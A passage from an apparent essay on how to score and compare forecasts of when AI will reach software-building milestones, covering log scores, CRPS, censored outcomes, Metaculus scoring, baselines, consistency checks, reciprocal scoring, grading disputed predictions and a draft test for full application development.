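A's and B's scores differ by 0.82, and e^0.82 is about 2.3, so the event was 2.3 times as likely to fall at that moment under A's forecast as under B's. The mathematician I. J. Good called such a difference the weight of evidence (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Somebody who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should now give A's a probability of about 69%. This is a modest shift for such different predictions, and a single event can rarely produce a much larger one.

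### The continuous ranked probability score

The log score of a date forecast depends only on the density it gave to the actual date, so C gets no credit for having been close. Some statisticians think this is right, because in their view a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to what happened. Weather forecasters have generally wanted credit for near misses, which is reasonable for dates too, since judges could easily disagree by three months about when an AI system first deployed an application.

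The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives such credit. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible date:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − y(t))² dt

where y(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The result is in years, and lower is better. A forecaster who is completely certain of one date gets a CRPS equal to the error in years, so the ordinary count of "years early or late" is the CRPS of somebody who admits no uncertainty.

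For an event in April 2026, A's CRPS is 0.84 years and B's is 5.98. Nearly all of B's penalty comes from dates after the event, for which B still gave a high chance that it hadn't happened. C's CRPS is 0.20 years, much better than A's.

| Forecaster | Error of the median | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.25 years early | −2.22 | 0.84 years |
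| B | 8.75 years late | −3.04 | 5.98 years |
| C | 0.25 years early | −2.93 | 0.20 years |

The log score ranks A ahead of C and the CRPS ranks C ahead of A, although both scores are proper. Under a proper score, the true distribution has the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Whoever runs a comparison therefore has to decide what matters more. The CRPS suits a reader who wants to know roughly when to expect the event, and the log score suits one who would suffer badly from relying on C's false certainty.

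An improper score does much more harm than a debatable choice between proper ones. Gneiting and Raftery tested several scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the American Northwest, made from a set of five computer runs. The true errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs suggested, so a good score should reward widening the spread. The CRPS was best when the spread was multiplied by 1.62, and the log score when it was multiplied by 2.41. The plain density, without the logarithm, was best when the spread was multiplied by 0.05, so it would have rewarded forecasters for making a spread that was already too narrow about twenty times narrower.

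The CRPS has its own weakness for long-range forecasts because it needs a distribution with a finite average. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event will never happen, and it does happen, every later year adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the penalty, which grows without limit. A comparison that includes such a forecaster must stop the sum at some year.

### When the event hasn't happened

If the judges rule that level 4 had not arrived by December 2026, 3.92 years after the forecasts, there is no arrival date at which to read off a density. The log score instead uses the survival probability, S(t) = 1 − F(t), which is the forecaster's probability that the event is still to come after *t* years. At 3.92 years, it was 40% for A and 80% for B.

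| Verdict | What enters the logarithm | A | B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happened in April 2026 | Density at 3.25 years | ln 0.109 = −2.22 | ln 0.048 = −3.04 | A |
| Not by December 2026 | Survival probability at 3.92 years | ln 0.404 = −0.91 | ln 0.797 = −0.23 | B |

Which forecast scores better therefore depends on the ruling on whether one breathing app qualifies. If the app doesn't qualify, someone who started out giving the forecasts equal weight should give B's about 66% of the weight.

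Scores can be compared only if they are for the same verdict. The difference between A's −0.91 and −2.22 doesn't show which outcome favors A, because the first is the logarithm of a survival probability, which has no unit, and the second is the logarithm of a density, which is a probability per unit of time. The second score therefore depends on the unit, here a year. Measured per decade, A's density in April 2026 is 1.09 and its score is +0.09, which is higher than −0.91. Measured per month, its score is −4.70. The gap between A and B is 0.82 in every unit, because changing the unit shifts both scores by the same amount.

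Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that this two-part log score is proper. Their argument first takes the scoring day *c* as given. By that day the event has either happened on some particular date or not happened yet, and these outcomes cover every possibility. If the true density is f and the true survival probability S, a forecaster who states f* and S* can expect

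∫ f(t) ln f*(t) dt + S(c) ln S*(c)

with the integral running from 0 to *c*. This is an ordinary expected log score with one extra outcome, "later than *c*", so stating the true values gives the highest result. Since that holds for every scoring day, it also holds on average when the day is random.

The score doesn't measure how well a forecaster spread the probability after the scoring day. B could have put the whole 80% in 2027 or in the twenty-fourth century and still scored −0.23.

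### Why the scoring day must not depend on the event

The proof assumes that when observation ends is independent of when the event happens, after accounting for known differences between cases. This assumption fails in a medical study if patients drop out because they are about to get worse. The researchers then stop observing these patients just before the event, so a forecast that puts the event too late scores better than it should.

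AI forecasts can fail in the same way. At about the time models became able to exceed a time horizon of 16 hours, METR warned that its measurements above that length were unreliable. Suppose the judges of a forecast of when the time horizon will reach 40 hours stop at the last reliable measurement and record "not yet". They stop because models have become so capable, which is also a reason to expect the 40-hour horizon soon. Enough verdicts like this would make forecasters who predicted late dates look skilled. Scoring every forecast on 31 December 2026, a date fixed in advance, prevents the models' capability from determining when the judges score, though the judges still need some way to find out what has happened by then.

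Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, proved a similar result for the log score, but found that it can fail when there is some chance that neither the event nor the end of observation ever happens. Their expected score leaves those cases out, so a forecast that gives too small a chance of "never" can get a better expected score than the true one. This matters for AI because a forecaster may believe there is a 15% chance that level 5 will never arrive. A fixed scoring day removes the problem for the log score if every question still open on that day receives its survival score, because no case is then left out.

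Other scores adapted to censored events are less dependable. One version of the Brier score gives extra weight to the cases that have not dropped out. If a quarter have dropped out by some date, each of the rest counts for 4/3. Zobolas and colleagues showed that this score is strictly proper under independent censoring if every case eventually ends, but that leftover cases bias it towards forecasts that put the event too early. The bias grows at later dates. In a simulation with random drop-outs and a fixed end, a wrong forecast scored significantly better than the true one at the latest date in about 6% of runs, even with 10,000 cases per run. Rindt and colleagues found that the score also fails when some kinds of case drop out sooner than others and the weights ignore this.

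The most obvious adaptation of the CRPS is worse. It adds up penalties for dates through the scoring day if the event hasn't happened by then, and for all dates, including later ones, if it has. A forecaster scored before 2040 can therefore lose points for doubting that the event will happen by 2040, but never for being sure that it will.

B could exploit this by claiming that the event was certain to come immediately after the scoring day, without changing any probability up to December 2026. If the event happened in April 2026, this false claim would cut B's penalty from 5.98 years to 0.48. If it didn't happen, the claim would not add to B's penalty. In an example by Rindt and colleagues, this score gave a false distribution a penalty of 1.65 and the true one 3.88, while the two-part log score gave the true one the better score.

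### Checkpoints up to a fixed day

A simple fix is to score only the dates up to the scoring day, whether or not the event has happened. At each checkpoint that has passed, such as the end of 2025, everybody knows whether the event had occurred by then, so the ordinary Brier score applies without any weighting or guesses about the future. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper yes-or-no scores over different thresholds is also proper for any fixed set of weights. A forecaster who is honest at every checkpoint gets the lowest expected penalty at each one, and so the lowest expected total.

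The weights must be fixed in advance because they can decide the winner. With equal weight on the ends of 2025 and 2026, A won by 0.41 to 0.66. If the event happened in April 2026 and every day from January 2023 to the scoring day 3.92 years later counts equally, A's penalty is 0.49 years and B's is 0.48, so B wins narrowly. The daily sum includes more than three years in which B was right to be doubtful and only eight months after the event. A would have won if they had been scored about ten days later.

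Both schemes are proper, so neither gave A or B a reason to lie in January 2023. But an organiser who chose between the schemes in December 2026, after working out who would win under each, could choose the winner. Yearly checkpoints are easier to explain, but the daily sum depends less on whether an event falls just before or just after a checkpoint.

### Turning three dates into a distribution

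Forecasters who give only their 10%, 50% and 90% dates leave somebody else to choose the curve.

Choosing an exponential was a strong assumption about A. It implies a 10% chance within five and a half months, by June 2023, and a 90% chance only after ten years. Someone who expected level 4 in early 2026 might well have given 1.5, 3 and 6 years as the 10%, 50% and 90% points instead. Each is twice the one before, so a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of time, fits all three exactly. On any bell curve the 90% point lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln 2 / 1.28, or 0.54.

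With this curve, A would score −1.49 instead of −2.22 if the event happened in April 2026, and −1.17 instead of −0.91 if it hadn't happened by December. Both curves have the same median, so recording only the median loses information that can change the score by more than half a point.

Real answers are seldom so tidy. In the 2016 survey of researchers, the median answers for simple Python code, at level 1, were 3, 10 and 20 years. The first gap is a factor of 3.3 and the second a factor of 2, so no single log-normal fits. A Weibull distribution, another common choice, has the form

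F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k)

Two of the dates determine the curve's two parameters, *k* and *s*. The 10% date gives (3/s)^k = −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and the 90% date gives (20/s)^k = −ln 0.1 = 2.303. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (20/3)^k = 21.9, so *k* is 1.63 and *s* is 12.0 years. The curve's median is then 9.6 years, close to the 10 that the researchers gave.

Other curves match all three dates, such as straight lines joining the points or a log-normal with different widths below and above the median. The table compares these curves with an exponential that matches only the median.

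| Curve | Dates matched | Chance within 5 years | Log score if the event comes after 5 years | Log score if it comes after 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight lines, reaching 100% at 50 years | All three | 21% | −2.86 | −5.70 |
| Log-normal with two widths | All three | 23% | −2.74 | −7.28 |
| Weibull | 10% and 90%, with the median slightly off | 21% | −2.79 | −8.35 |
| Exponential | 50% only | 29% | −3.02 | −5.44 |

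AI reached this milestone about five years after the survey, between the 10% and 50% dates. For an event at that time, the first three curves give scores within 0.12 of each other. For an event after 40 years, their scores differ by up to 2.65, although the researchers' answers are the same. The researchers put only 10% of the probability beyond 20 years, and the choice of curve determines how that 10% is spread over later dates. If the straight lines had reached 100% at 30 years instead of 50, their score for an event after 40 years would be minus infinity.

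A result that depends on the far tail partly reflects the choice of curve. Scoring the forecast with two or three different curves will reveal this dependence. When Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 survey, it rounded instead of using a curve.

Scoring the three dates themselves also avoids curves. Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper penalty for this. For a date to which the forecaster attached probability α, the penalty is α for each year that the event comes after it, or 1 − α for each year that the event comes before it. The penalty for a 10% date is therefore 0.1 per year if the event is later, as the forecaster expected, and 0.9 per year if it is earlier. The three dates from A's exponential are 0.46, 3 and 9.97 years. For an event at 3.25 years, the penalties are 0.28, 0.13 and 0.67, a total of 1.08. B's total is 8.18. This method needs no density, but it can't give a full score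 until the event happens, because it uses the event's date.

### How Metaculus scores dates

On a Metaculus date question, forecasters draw a probability density over a range of dates by combining up to five bell-like curves. Someone who expects level 5 either very soon or much later can draw a density with two humps. According to Metaculus, a question's writer can also leave the end of the range open, so that forecasters can give some probability to later dates. One question asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly. It hadn't flown by the end of the range, so the answer became "later than 29 March 2022".

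If the event happens within the question's date range, Metaculus scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the date it happened. If the event falls beyond the range, the score is the logarithm of the total probability the forecaster put there. This is the two-part log score, with the end of the range as the fixed scoring day.

Metaculus adds a small uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast, which prevents a score of minus infinity. It also limits how sharp a peak can be. This blocks a trick that Gneiting and Raftery describe from a forecasting competition in 2005, in which the log score rewarded entrants for concentrating density on the exact values that could occur. If a Metaculus question doesn't specify a day and the evidence shows only that something happened in January, the default answer is 15 January. Without the limit, a forecaster could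 use the same trick by putting a tall spike in the middle of every month.

The main published score, the Baseline score, compares a forecast with a flat one. If A and B had answered a question with a range of 20 years, the flat density would have been 0.05 per year. For an event in April 2026, the logarithm of A's density is 0.78 above that of the flat forecast and B's is 0.04 below, before Metaculus rescales the numbers. With a range of 40 years, A would have been 1.47 above and B 0.65 above. The same forecast from B would then have comfortably beaten "chance", only because the question's writer chose a longer range. The gap between A and B is 0.82 either way. Metaculus also publishes a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question and so doesn't depend on the range in this way.

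Forecasters can change their predictions while a question is open, and Metaculus averages the score over the whole period the question was scheduled to stay open. If the event happens early, the score for the remaining time is zero. A's advantage of 0.78 over the flat forecast would shrink to 0.13 on a question scheduled to stay open for 20 years, because only the first 3.25 years would count.

This rule avoids rewarding dishonest forecasts, though it seems harsh on somebody who was right. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The answer can become "yes" at any time but can become "no" only in 2030. If the average covered only the time until the answer was known, an early "yes" would give great weight to the first forecasts, while a "no" would spread the weight over all the years. Forecasters could then gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first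 and lowering it later. For the same reason, Metaculus refuses to move a question's closing date to an earlier date after the fact, unless the outcome is unrelated to its timing.

Forecasters may have to wait until 2043 for the result of a question with a 20-year range. Metaculus also allows a group of yes-or-no questions on one page, such as whether something will happen by 2025, by 2026 and by 2027, and scores each separately. With these checkpoints, A and B would have received their first result at the end of 2025, with B ahead.

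## How can forecasts be compared fairly when few dates have arrived?

Nobody can score a forecast of level 5 by its date yet, because AI hasn't reached level 5. We can still find fault with a forecast early if the forecaster got nearer questions wrong, gave probabilities that contradict each other, or revised in one direction so often that the next revision is predictable. A forecaster can pass all these checks and still be a decade off. Comparisons between forecasters also go wrong for simpler reasons, mainly that people remember the boldest predictions and count hits without considering how hard each one was.

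### Scoring the parts that have come due

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, some as far off as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known outcomes. Both the experts and the superforecasters had given low probabilities to the AI achievements that followed.

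| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

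These criticisms of the two groups' short-run expectations for AI are fair, but they are much weaker evidence about the long run. Across the whole tournament, a person's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. Epoch AI found much the same in the AI Digest survey. Answering a question about next year mostly requires knowing the current trend, while predicting a date for level 5 also requires judging whether that trend will change.

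### Ten predictions, one trend

Faster progress in language models probably contributed to all four AI outcomes, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate mistakes. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, and an error that large would be a good reason to stop forecasting. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the stated probabilities allow, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the smallest of the four numbers, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but people who make many forecasts will have a few like it.

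The same applies to success. Suppose someone makes ten predictions for 2027, each with a 50% chance, and all ten depend on whether time horizons keep doubling every four months. The chance of getting all ten right is then 50%, not 1 in 1,024. For cases in between, statisticians use an effective number of predictions,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the outcomes. With ten predictions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.8.

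AI Futures Project partly dealt with this by averaging over categories in calculating its pace multiplier. Including questions whose outcomes have different causes helps more. The tournament's forecasters were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. A scorer who looked only at AI would have concluded that the forecasters underestimate technology in general.

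### Two rules that a forecaster should beat

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple rule would have scored. In the tournament, individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The choice of questions somewhat favored these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

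When the forecast is a date, "nothing changes" means that the event is still as many years away as it was in the last forecast. Suppose a forecaster said in January 2021 that level 3 was 12 years away, and in January 2023 that it was 6 years away, that is, in January 2029. The first rule counts the same 12 years from January 2023 and gives January 2035. For the second rule, suppose that agents could finish ten-minute jobs in January 2023, that this length doubled every seven months, and that level 3 required eight-hour jobs. Going from ten minutes to eight hours takes about 5.6 doublings, or 39 months, which gives April 2026.

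AI reached level 3, for small web applications, by February 2026. The forecaster's date was 2.9 years too late, the first rule's 8.9 years and the trend's two months. So the forecaster had learned something since 2021, but would have done better by extending the trend. The trend's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of eight-hour jobs as the threshold. With 40-hour jobs, it would have given August 2027, which is a year and a half too late but still closer than the forecaster's date.

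The LEAP panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 can be compared with extrapolated trends. Starting from 1.5 hours in mid-April, the long-run doubling time of 210 days gives 3.5 hours, and the faster doubling time of 135 days gives 5.7. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, so they added almost nothing to the slower trend. If the true figure is above about 4.5 hours, the faster trend will have been closer. Whoever runs such a comparison has to record which years the trend covers before the result is known, because otherwise they can always find some trend that would have beaten the experts.

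### Comparing people who answered different questions

Some questions are much harder than others. Suppose one forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.10 on questions where the typical participant scored 0.08, and another has 0.24 where the typical participant scored 0.30. The first has the better raw score but did worse than the typical participant on the same questions. GJ Open, a public forecasting platform, ranks people by their accuracy relative to others in the same set of questions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Metaculus' Peer score works on the same principle.

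A relative score depends on which forecasters are being compared. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% earns a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% earns 0.95, so the experts did better, since lower is better. Somebody who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten both. Comparisons should therefore include simple rules like this as if they were participants. Timing matters too, because a person who answers the week before the deadline has seen more evidence than one who answered two years earlier.

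### Do the probabilities contradict each other?

We can find contradictions in a forecast before any outcome is known. Suppose someone gives AI a 40% chance of reaching level 5 by 2030 and a 30% chance of reaching level 4. AI can't reach level 5 without reaching level 4, so the first number is too high or the second is too low. A bettor could exploit this by selling the forecaster a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if AI reaches level 5 by 2030, and buying one from them for 30 cents that pays $1 if AI reaches level 4 by then. The bettor ends up at least 10 cents ahead whatever happens, because the second ticket covers any payment on the first.

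Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They wrote ten logical checks and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning from each contradiction. In their set-up, a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite loses about 1 cent, while one who gives 89% and 1% loses nearly 6 cents. Both totals are ten points away from 100%, but errors close to 0% or 100% are more serious.

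Paleka and colleagues then tested forecasters built on language models, using questions that came due within a few months. The more coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. When the researchers built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions, it did better on the checks they had targeted, but its forecasts were no more accurate. Coherence seems to be a side effect of good forecasting, so a forecaster can be coherent without being skilled. For example, a person who is certain that AI will never get past level 3 is perfectly coherent, even if they turn out to be wrong.

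The method also needs several linked probabilities from the same person. An executive who names one year can't contradict himself.

### Do the revisions drift?

One of the ten checks leads to a test of how forecasters revise their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and a trial next month will provide evidence about it. She thinks the trial has an even chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, she will raise her forecast to 60%, and if it fails, she will lower it to 20%. The average of the two is 40%, which matches her current forecast, as it should. If she expected next month's forecast to average 50%, she would already have reason to say 50% today.

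A rational forecaster therefore can't predict the direction of her own revisions. If her probabilities rise at nearly every update across many unrelated questions, she is probably reacting too slowly to the news.

The test works on probabilities for a fixed deadline, averaged over events that happened and events that didn't, but not on median dates. Forecaster A from the scoring examples, whose median in January 2023 was three years away, gave a 60% chance of level 4 by the end of 2026. Under A's distribution, the median stays three years away until the event happens, so the median date slips by a month every month. If nothing had happened by the end of 2025, A's probability for the 2026 deadline would have fallen to 21%. This fall wouldn't mean that A had made a mistake, because A's original forecast also gave a 50% chance that the event would happen by then, which would have raised the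 probability to 100%. The average of 100% and 21% is about the original 60%.

Revisions can also be too large. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) proved in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that a rational person's beliefs move, on average, as much as their uncertainty shrinks. For a yes-or-no event, movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). A forecaster who starts at 30% has an uncertainty of 0.21, so her total movement should average 0.21 by the time the answer is known. Ten swings between 30% and 70% add up to a movement of 1.6, and a rational forecaster who starts at 30% would move that much at most 13% of the time.

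Both tests need a lot of data. Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his date for full coding automation only a handful of times, which is too few to establish a drift, and several surprises in a row can lead an honest forecaster to revise repeatedly in one direction. A person who never revises also passes both tests, though for a bad reason.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to reward careful forecasts on questions that may never have an answer. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and be honest, the best strategy is to work out the truth.

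In their first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group could win prizes based on a Brier score, another based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by random draw. The table shows the typical person's error, on a scale where 0 is the control group's average and lower is better.

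| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error over five estimates, from the 5% to the 95% point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score on central estimates and slightly worse over the whole range. It did better than no scoring on both measures. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, at least on questions that resolve within a month.

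The second experiment shows its main weakness, which is that forecasters who rely on the same information can easily make the same mistakes. In summer 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams had read the same models and news, and they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate of total American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual count was almost 379,000.

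Software forecasts have this problem too. Two teams that both extend METR's curve will agree closely about level 5, and both will be wrong if long time horizons don't lead to reliable maintenance. The method can also penalize the more accurate forecast. Someone who in 2022 gave AI a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold would have scored better by stating 2% if the other team had been the tournament's superforecasters.

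Karger and colleagues also point out that a lazy guess wins if all forecasters expect each other to submit it, and that forecasters may withhold what they alone know. Large teams reduce the second risk, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In the second experiment, 12 of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such methods as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, which seems the right role for them.

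### Which predictions get checked

Jessica Taylor collects predictions about AI every year and checks them when they come due. In *2025 in AI predictions* she judged 12 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or mostly false. Nine of the ten overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own, underestimated it.

Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. People who expect an ordinary year rarely post about it, so the list isn't good evidence that people usually overestimate AI.

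Checking predictions before most of their dates have arrived adds to this effect. Imagine that ten people predict level 5 for ten different dates, every two years from January 2024 to January 2042, and that it arrives in January 2033. Five of them are too early and five too late, so the group has no bias. But in December 2026 only the first two dates have passed, so anyone who checks the predictions that have come due will find that all of them were too early.

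Marking a forecast "false" also discards its probability. One of Taylor's 12 forecasts gave a 60% chance that an AI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. That didn't happen, but the forecast's Brier score of 0.36 is much better than the 1 it would have received at 100%.

A reader suggested using software to collect every prediction by about 100 prominent commentators. That would remove Taylor's choices from the sample but not the commentators' choices about when to speak. A better sample would be every question about software that a forecasting site opened in a given year, because the site chose those questions before anyone knew the answers.

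### Thirty-three hits out of 69

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids much of this selection. Its team makes about ten predictions each year for the following twelve months and grades every one. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

Neither percentage measures skill, because the predictions came without probabilities. If the team gave each prediction a 48% chance, it was perfectly calibrated on average and its Brier score was 0.25. If it gave each a 90% chance, its score was 0.43, which is very poor. The difficulty of the predictions matters just as much. It was fairly safe to predict that challengers would fail to weaken NVIDIA's position within a year, but much harder to predict that a generative video game would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming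 site Twitch. A team could raise its hit rate to 90% by making only safe predictions. The team notes that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark, since most of its predictions concern unlikely events.

The ten predictions from 2025 have probabilities because *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* asked the AI model GPT-5 Pro for them at the time. They ranged from 14% to 74% and added up to 3.4 expected hits. The predictions resulted in two hits, five partials and three misses. The total is 2 if partials count for nothing, which is worse than expected, and 4.5 if they count as half, which is better.

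Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. In 2024 the team predicted that an app or website made by someone with no coding ability would go viral. This prediction concerns level 4 but doesn't require AI to do the building. The team counted it as a hit because Formula Bot, a tool for writing spreadsheet formulas, drew 100,000 visitors overnight and earned $30,000 in three months. But this happened before the prediction. Popolizio's *900K Users As A Bootstrapped Solopreneur* says the tool went live in September 2022, and No Code MBA's *No code success story* (2023) reported both figures in September 2023. Its maker also built the site with Bubble, a visual tool, instead of asking an AI for it.

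Another hit required an image-recognition model to match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters. According to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, the model "almost matched" it, and based on the counts given there, it had about a fifth of the parameters. The team has also been too strict with itself. One policy researcher thought it could have claimed seven or eight hits for 2024 instead of five. We know about these cases because the team publishes a reason for every verdict, which few forecasters do.

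### Grading disputed wording

GPT-5 Pro's score on those ten predictions from 2025 depends heavily on how partial successes are counted. Its Brier score is 0.16 if all five partial successes count as misses and 0.29 if they all count as hits, which is worse than saying 50% every time. The following procedure doesn't remove such disagreements, but it makes it harder for anyone to favour a friend when settling them.

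1. Write the criteria before anyone knows the outcome. For an old prediction this is too late, so one person should write criteria from the original text before others collect the evidence.
2. Name the judges in advance. There should be at least three, and none should have a bet or a published forecast on the question.
3. Hide the author. The judges receive the claim, its date and the evidence, and someone rewords any phrase that would give the speaker away.
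4. Ask each judge for two verdicts. On the strict reading, every condition must hold literally. On the lenient reading, the main point must hold, as an ordinary reader would have understood it at the time.
5. Publish both verdicts, the evidence and the split among the judges, and calculate every score twice.

One simple app might satisfy the lenient reading of Ngo's "whole apps" but not the strict one. No evidence could satisfy the strict reading of Marcus's "bug-free" code, and it is better to discover that before the deadline. Hiding the author works badly for famous claims, because any judge who follows AI will recognise a prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months, even if it is reworded.

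### A test for level 5

Level 5 needs more careful criteria than the other levels because it covers almost any ordinary application and a long period of use. It would count as reached if the draft criteria below were met.

| Element | Criterion |
| --- | --- |
| Requests | A named organisation collects 2,000 plain-language requests from small firms that want an ordinary web or mobile application and agree to use it. It publishes its rules for excluding requests, then draws 181 at random after the laboratory has fixed which AI system it will enter. |
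| Permitted help | People may open accounts, prove their identity, pay bills and answer the system's questions as a customer would. Nobody may write code, change settings, diagnose a fault or restart a stalled agent. The organisation logs every intervention. |
| Hidden tests | Independent testers write at least 30 tests for each application from the request and the customer's answers, before they see the result. The application must pass every test of a function that the customer called essential, and 95% of the others. |
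| Security | A professional spends two days attacking each application at launch and again after six months. A stranger must not be able to read private data, take over an account or change a payment. |
| Operation | The application serves real users for 12 months and is available 99.5% of the time. The system fixes faults and carries out two changes that the customer asks for. |
| Success rate | At most 4 of the 181 applications fail on any of these points. |
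| Date | If the system passes, the date of level 5 is the day it received the requests. |

The permitted help is narrower than in Manifold's market on whole apps, where people could deploy the application themselves.

The number 181 comes from the success rate that the test has to support. A system with a true success rate of 95% would have a 0.95^n chance of *n* successes in a row, which is 5.1% for 58 successes and 4.8% for 59. So 59 successes in a row are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%.

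A test that requires success on all 59 applications would often fail good systems, though. A system with a 99% success rate would pass only 55% of the time. If the test instead used 181 applications and allowed up to 4 failures, that system would pass about 96% of the time, and a system with a 95% success rate would be about as unlikely to pass as before. At two days per attack and two attacks per application, a security tester would need 724 days to test 181 applications, compared with 236 days for 59.

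The calculation assumes that the applications fail independently. If all 181 sites used the same payment company and it changed its interface, they could all break at once, and the sample would be evidence about one event instead of 181. The organisation should therefore report how many failures shared a cause. It should also count only each system's first attempt and publish every attempt. A system with a true rate of 95% has a 39% chance of passing the 59-application test at least once in ten tries, so a laboratory that entered a slightly different version every month could pass by luck within a year.

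Level 5 requires a year of operation, which delays the result. A system that received its requests in June 2027 could not pass before June 2028, so anyone scoring level 5 forecasts at the end of 2027 would have to record "not yet" and correct it later.

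## Why do long-range predictions miss in both directions?

Many forecasters expected AI to write working code much later than it did, and others expected companies to hand their software over to AI much sooner than they have. A single habit can produce both kinds of miss. Someone who always predicts "about ten years" is too early when the event is more than ten years away and too late when it is closer. Other causes produce only one kind of miss. Mistaking a demonstration for a reliable product tends to make predictions too early, while not knowing what AI can already do tends to make them too late. Researchers have measured a few of these causes, but people proposed most of them as explanations only after seeing the miss.

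### Twenty-five years ahead

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, because the foundation he worked for used such forecasts in making grants. He learned little, partly because many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and the internet fits that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had reliable figures to check them against. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and in many exercises nobody seems to have planned to check the answers, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard. He found no study that covered a large and varied set of long-range forecasts and avoided these problems.

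Work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due only in 2022.

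Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it more accurately than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat a rule based on the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with forecast length two and a half times as fast as they did for proliferation. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders, although the bias on borders was statistically clear only at five years.

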